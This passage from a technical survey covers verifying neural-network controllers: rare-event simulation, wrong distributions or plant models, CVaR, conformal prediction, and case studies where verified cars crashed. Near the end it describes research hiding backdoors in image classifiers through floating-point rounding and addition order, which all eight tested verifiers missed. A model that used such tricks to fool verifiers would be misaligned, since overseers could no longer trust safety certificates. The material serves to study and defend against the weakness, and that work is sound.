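The estimate can still be badly wrong if the system has another way to fail. Suppose the network also makes a mistake when z lies between −4.1 and −4. The probability of this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the true failure probability is about 40 times the estimate. But each run of a simulation centred on 5 has only about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing such a z. The 570 runs would almost certainly miss this failure, so their calculated error would still be 10 per cent.

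A proof about the rest of the space can turn the estimate into a bound. If a worst-case tool proves that the system cannot fail for z below 5, every failing run has a weight of at most exp(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A standard concentration inequality then limits the error of an estimate from 10,000 runs to 7 × 10⁻⁸ with 99.9 per cent confidence, so the engineer could establish a failure probability below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The zero-failure rule would need over 17 million runs to establish the same bound.

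Splitting leaves the noise unchanged and copies runs that move towards failure. The engineer defines levels between normal operation and failure, such as decreasing distances to an obstacle. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the simulator saves its state and starts several new runs from there with fresh noise. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If there are six levels and each probability is 0.1, the product is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, 6,000 short runs give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 23 per cent, if the saved states represent each level well. Plain simulation would need about 18 million runs to reach the same standard error.

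Splitting works poorly when runs that end in failure do not get there through the chosen levels. Suppose most crashes follow a misread sign, which happens in one run out of 100,000 while the car is still far from any obstacle. In 99 out of 100 experiments, none of the first 1,000 runs contains the misreading, so the later copies also lack it and the estimate is too low. In the remaining experiment, the misreading is heavily over-represented and the estimate is much too high. The average over many experiments can be correct even though almost every experiment understates the risk.

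## What happens when the model or the probabilities are wrong?

An analyst has to choose a distribution to compute a failure probability, and disturbance limits to prove a worst-case guarantee. Both results also depend on a model of the plant. If any of these is wrong, the result can be invalid even if the calculation is correct.

### When the distribution is wrong

The noisy loop next x = 0.5x + w fails when x is at least 0.8 away from zero. If the noise w is normal with standard deviation 0.1, the probability of failure over 1,000 steps is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the real standard deviation is 0.15, the failure probability is about 0.004, almost a million times as high.

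Small failure probabilities are this sensitive because they depend on the tail of the distribution, where engineers have the least data. Suppose one step in 10,000 brings a gust of 1.5. Nine times out of ten, a sample of 1,000 measurements would contain none of these gusts, yet they cause a failure in about 10 per cent of 1,000-step runs. The distribution can also change after deployment, as tyres wear or as drivers take the car to a colder country.

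Failure probabilities are less informative if an adversary picks the initial state. If the states that lead to failure fill a millionth of the initial set, starting from a uniformly random state causes failure in one run per million on average, but an attacker who knows one of those states can make every run fail. Worst-case analysis covers such an attacker, as long as the attacker stays within the initial set and the disturbance limits.

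For milder errors, the damage has a simple limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If the real distribution lies within τ of the assumed one, then

real failure probability ≤ computed failure probability + τ

With τ = 0.01, a computed probability of 2 per cent supports a claim of "at most 3 per cent", but one of one in a million supports only "at most about 1 per cent".

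### When the limits are wrong

Disturbance limits are assumptions too. If w never exceeds 0.3 in size, a loop that starts within 0.6 of zero stays there, so it is safe. The proof does not cover a run with a single disturbance of 0.31, although that run would probably be harmless. Raising the limit covers more runs, but with any limit above 0.4 the reachable set eventually overlaps the unsafe states. Normally distributed noise has no limit, so it makes every state reachable.

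*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) accounts for sensor errors by modelling the controller's estimate of the state as the true state plus a bounded error. It combines the sensor, estimator and controller into one closed loop. A network verifier bounds the commands the controller could give for any estimate within the error limit, and the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation assumes the worst of them. Lin, Pinto and Bansal note that a large enough limit covers any error that occurs in use, but makes the analysis more conservative.

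Another objection is that the verdict "an unsafe state is reachable" cannot rank two designs. Engineers can compare the designs' safety margins instead. Suppose a plant in state x moves to x + u, and its controller sets u = −k(x + e), where e is the sensor error. Without errors, k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 both halve the distance from zero at every step. With errors of up to 0.1, the first controller keeps the state within 0.1 of zero and the second only within 0.3. If states 0.8 or more from zero are unsafe, the first controller can tolerate errors three times as large as the second can.

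Lin and colleagues propose choosing a controller's settings by the safety margin from a given starting state or by the volume of the safe set. Both measures reflect only the worst case, so a controller with a smaller margin may fail less often in ordinary use.

### Taking the worst over a family of distributions

Distributionally robust analysis combines the worst-case and probabilistic approaches. The engineer specifies a family of distributions, such as all those with a given mean and covariance, and computes the highest risk under any of them.

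In the noisy loop, x has a long-run variance of 0.0133. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of being at least 0.8 from zero at any one step to

0.0133 / 0.8² = 0.021

for every distribution with mean zero and this variance. Under the normal distribution the probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so robustness comes at a high price. The bound is much less sensitive to errors in the variance, however. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.1, it rises only from 2.1 to 4.7 per cent.

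A failure probability also counts a scrape and a high-speed crash equally. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst ε share of cases. Suppose 1 per cent of runs cause a loss of 100 and the rest cause none. The worst 5 per cent of runs then have an average loss of 20. If each crash became ten times as costly, CVaR would rise to 200, while the failure probability would stay the same. The general formula is

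CVaR = minimum over β of [ β + (1/ε) · average of max(loss − β, 0) ]

The best β is the loss at which the worst ε share of outcomes begins. If a positive loss means "unsafe", a CVaR of at most zero implies that the failure probability is at most ε.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) applies worst-case CVaR to neural networks. For a quadratic loss, the highest CVaR over all distributions with a given mean and covariance can be found by solving a semidefinite program. The calculation can therefore be built into verification methods that already describe neurons by quadratic constraints, such as Reach-SDP.

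Kishida's closed-loop example has a linear plant with two state variables and a controller with three hidden neurons. The state has mean zero and a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate. The CVaR condition gives a circle around zero with squared radius

r² = 1/(2ε)

and the method then finds a small ellipse that contains the next state for every start in the circle. An older method uses a chance constraint, which requires the state to lie in the circle with probability at least p. With ε = 1 − p, the two methods give the same circle and the same ellipse.

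They coincide because the same distribution is the worst case for both. It puts probability ε on the circle and the rest at the centre. All cases in the tail then have the same loss, so their average equals the loss at the tail's edge. Using CVaR therefore has no advantage here, though Kishida's method also accepts other input shapes, such as polytopes.

For ε = 0.1, the circle has 4.3 times the area of one that would hold 90 per cent of a normal distribution. For ε = 0.001, it has 145 times the area of one that would hold 99.9 per cent. In Kishida's experiment, some samples from a heavy-tailed distribution still fell outside the sets, as the guarantee allows. The example covers only one step, and a second step would require bounds on the mean and covariance of the new state.

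### When real runs differ from simulated ones

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the real run comes from the same distribution as the held-out simulations. Hashemi and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing any distribution within a chosen distance τ of the simulator's. To compensate, they set the threshold for a lower miss probability than the one they want to guarantee. If the target is ε, the distance is total variation and there are m held-out runs, the stricter level is

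ε̄ = 1 − (1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + τ)

For ε = 5 per cent, τ = 3 per cent and 10,000 runs, ε̄ is just under 2 per cent. The threshold then has to exceed about 98 per cent of the held-out scores instead of 95 per cent.

This enlarges the set more if the probability of a prediction error falls slowly as the size of the error grows. For normally distributed errors in one coordinate, the threshold rises by 19 per cent, from 1.96 to 2.33 standard deviations. If the probability of an error larger than a falls only as 1/a², the threshold rises by 58 per cent. The same increases in each of 12 coordinates would multiply the set's volume by about 8 in the first case and 240 in the second. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train their predictor to minimise a high quantile of its errors, because minimising the mean squared error can leave a few very large errors.

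If τ is at least as large as ε, the method gives no guarantee. A coverage of 99.99 per cent would require the simulator to match reality to within less than 0.0001, and the engineer has to justify that number. Small differences can accumulate over a run. For example, raising the standard deviation of normal noise by 10 per cent shifts the distribution of a single noise value by about 0.05, but shifts the distribution of a 100-step noise sequence by about 0.5. However, τ only has to cover the shift in the scores, which may be much smaller.

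### When the plant model is wrong

If the plant model's next state is never more than δ from the real one, an analyst can make the enclosure cover the real system by adding a disturbance of size δ to the model. These model errors build up like the method's own errors, so over a long run their total is guaranteed to stay bounded only if the loop's Lipschitz constant is below 1. The analyst can estimate δ from tests of the real machine, but those tests cannot rule out larger errors in untested states.

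Some errors are too large to treat this way. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car never hits the one ahead, however long it drives, if its controller satisfies a condition on distance, speed and braking. They then found that in the highway simulator where neural controllers for this problem had learned to drive, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed by 5. At a speed of 10 with a target of 20, "braking" changed the target to 15, so the car accelerated. The proof assumed that braking slows the car, so it did not apply to these controllers.

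Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that sets the acceleration directly. When its car had weaker brakes than in training and the car in front made emergency stops, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The simulated drivers in training rarely braked hard, so the network had not learned to allow for it.

A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 runs. But a verifier found 11,059 regions of inputs where the network could choose an unsafe action, and simulations from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car. The two results are compatible because the verifier searched specifically for unsafe cases, while the 1,000 safe runs show only, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.7 per cent for the starts used in the test.

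In 40 cases the simulated car crashed even when it braked, which the proof rules out. These crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones.

The condition from the proof can also serve as a monitor while the car is driving. If the network chooses an action that violates it, a fallback controller brakes instead. With this monitor, the first network had no crashes in the 1,000 emergency-stop runs. The monitor still depends on correct sensor readings and on the car having the assumed braking power.

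### A verified racing car that crashed

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared proofs with the behaviour of a real machine. Their small racing car drove at up to 2.4 metres per second through hallways with right-angled turns. A laser scanner measured the distance to the walls, and a network with two hidden layers turned the measurements into steering commands. They used the tool Verisig to try to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

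The scanner produces 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. Most of the computing time went into the car and scanner models rather than the network, because uncertainty about the car's position makes it unclear which wall a ray hits. Of twelve controllers that used 21 rays, Verisig verified seven, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve controllers, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without the covers. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

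| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Without covers on the reflective surfaces, one verified controller completed none of its ten runs and another completed only two. The proof assumed that every ray returns the correct distance to a wall. A reflective surface can deflect a ray, and the scanner then reports open space. Some rays failed in this way even with the covers in place. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the turn in simulation, they saw similar crashes.

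They conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the real environment resembles the model. The counts support a weaker conclusion, because the unverified controllers did as well as the verified ones when the surfaces were covered. The training algorithm made more difference. Without the covers, controllers trained with one algorithm completed 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with the other completed 22.

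Adding the fault to the model would be hard for either kind of analysis. If any five of the 21 rays can fail, a worst-case analysis has to cover 20,349 combinations at every command. A probabilistic analysis would require estimates of how often rays fail and how the failures depend on each other, since the same shiny surface can deflect several rays over many consecutive scans.

### Putting a distribution over the plant model

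If the engineer learns a model of the plant from data, a Bayesian neural network can represent the uncertainty in that model. It has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution to a posterior, and the resulting predictions should be more spread out where the data leave the plant's motion uncertain.

In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (2024), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. They divide the state space into cells and work backwards from the goal, whose cells have the value 1. For every other cell, they look for sets of weights that send all its states into cells with values of at least v whenever the noise stays within a chosen limit. The cell's new value is v multiplied by the posterior probability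 of those weights and by the probability that the noise stays within that limit.

The method was tested on a point mass that has to move around obstacles in the plane. In the hardest layout, an ordinary learned controller succeeded in 81.5 per cent of simulated runs, but the lower bound averaged 0.19 over all cells. A controller chosen to maximise the bound succeeded in every simulated run, and its bound averaged 0.71. Certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

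The bounds hold only for the posterior the engineer computed. Exact posteriors are intractable, so Wicker and colleagues compared two approximations on one layout. For the learned controllers, the average bound was 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, and 0.40 with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution. They attribute the higher bound to variational inference tending to underestimate uncertainty, so it is not evidence that the controller is safer.

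Their model also draws new weights at every step, ten times a second, although a real plant's physics does not change that often. Redrawing lets errors cancel that would otherwise accumulate. Suppose an unknown drift moves the state by either +0.1 or −0.1 per step, each with probability one half, and the system fails at a distance of 3 from zero. Within 50 steps, every run fails if the drift is fixed, but only about 3 in 100,000 fail if the model redraws it at each step.

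### When the computer rounds

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a proof. They found counterexamples to one verifier's robustness results and built networks for which another verifier produced incorrect results.

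Even the order of additions matters. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. The sum

1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

is 2 from left to right. If the computer starts with 16,777,216, adds the two ones separately and then subtracts, the result is 0. Graphics processors often add in a different order from ordinary processors, and the order can change with the number of inputs they process at once.

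Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide backdoors in an image classifier. One version had an accuracy of 98.11 per cent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switched between these accuracies on the same processor when the batch size changed from 1 to 10. All eight verifiers they tested, including tools based on CROWN and on zonotopes, missed the backdoor in the precision test and in the hardest test of addition order. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this, because it protects the bounds for the ideal network, not the deployed one. Szász and colleagues think a practical solution requires the deployment computer to use a fixed order of operations and the verifier to follow that order exactly.

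Rounding errors seem to matter much less in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from a formally verified tool for three ordinary image classifiers. The search found them only for image changes of size 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and found none at the usual sizes, from 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then added a bias of a million to the neurons of one layer and cancelled it in the next, which amplified the rounding errors. The modified digit classifier lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual size were false.

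Murray handles rounding error by bounding its largest possible size separately and requiring that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. The check takes milliseconds per image and eliminates few certificates on most of the ordinary networks.

These experiments concern single decisions. In a closed loop, rounding acts as a small disturbance at every step. If it moves the next state by at most 10⁻⁶ and the Lipschitz constant is 1, the total effect after 500 steps is at most 0.0005. This is harmless for most of the benchmarks but is half of the cart-pole's final tolerance of 0.001. The effect can be much larger if the network picks between actions such as "brake" and "accelerate", because a tiny error can change which action it picks when their scores are nearly equal. A sound analysis then has to follow both actions wherever their scores are that close.

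Simulations include the rounding automatically if they run the deployed program on the deployed hardware. A test on a different processor could miss a backdoor like those of Szász and colleagues, no matter how many runs it used.
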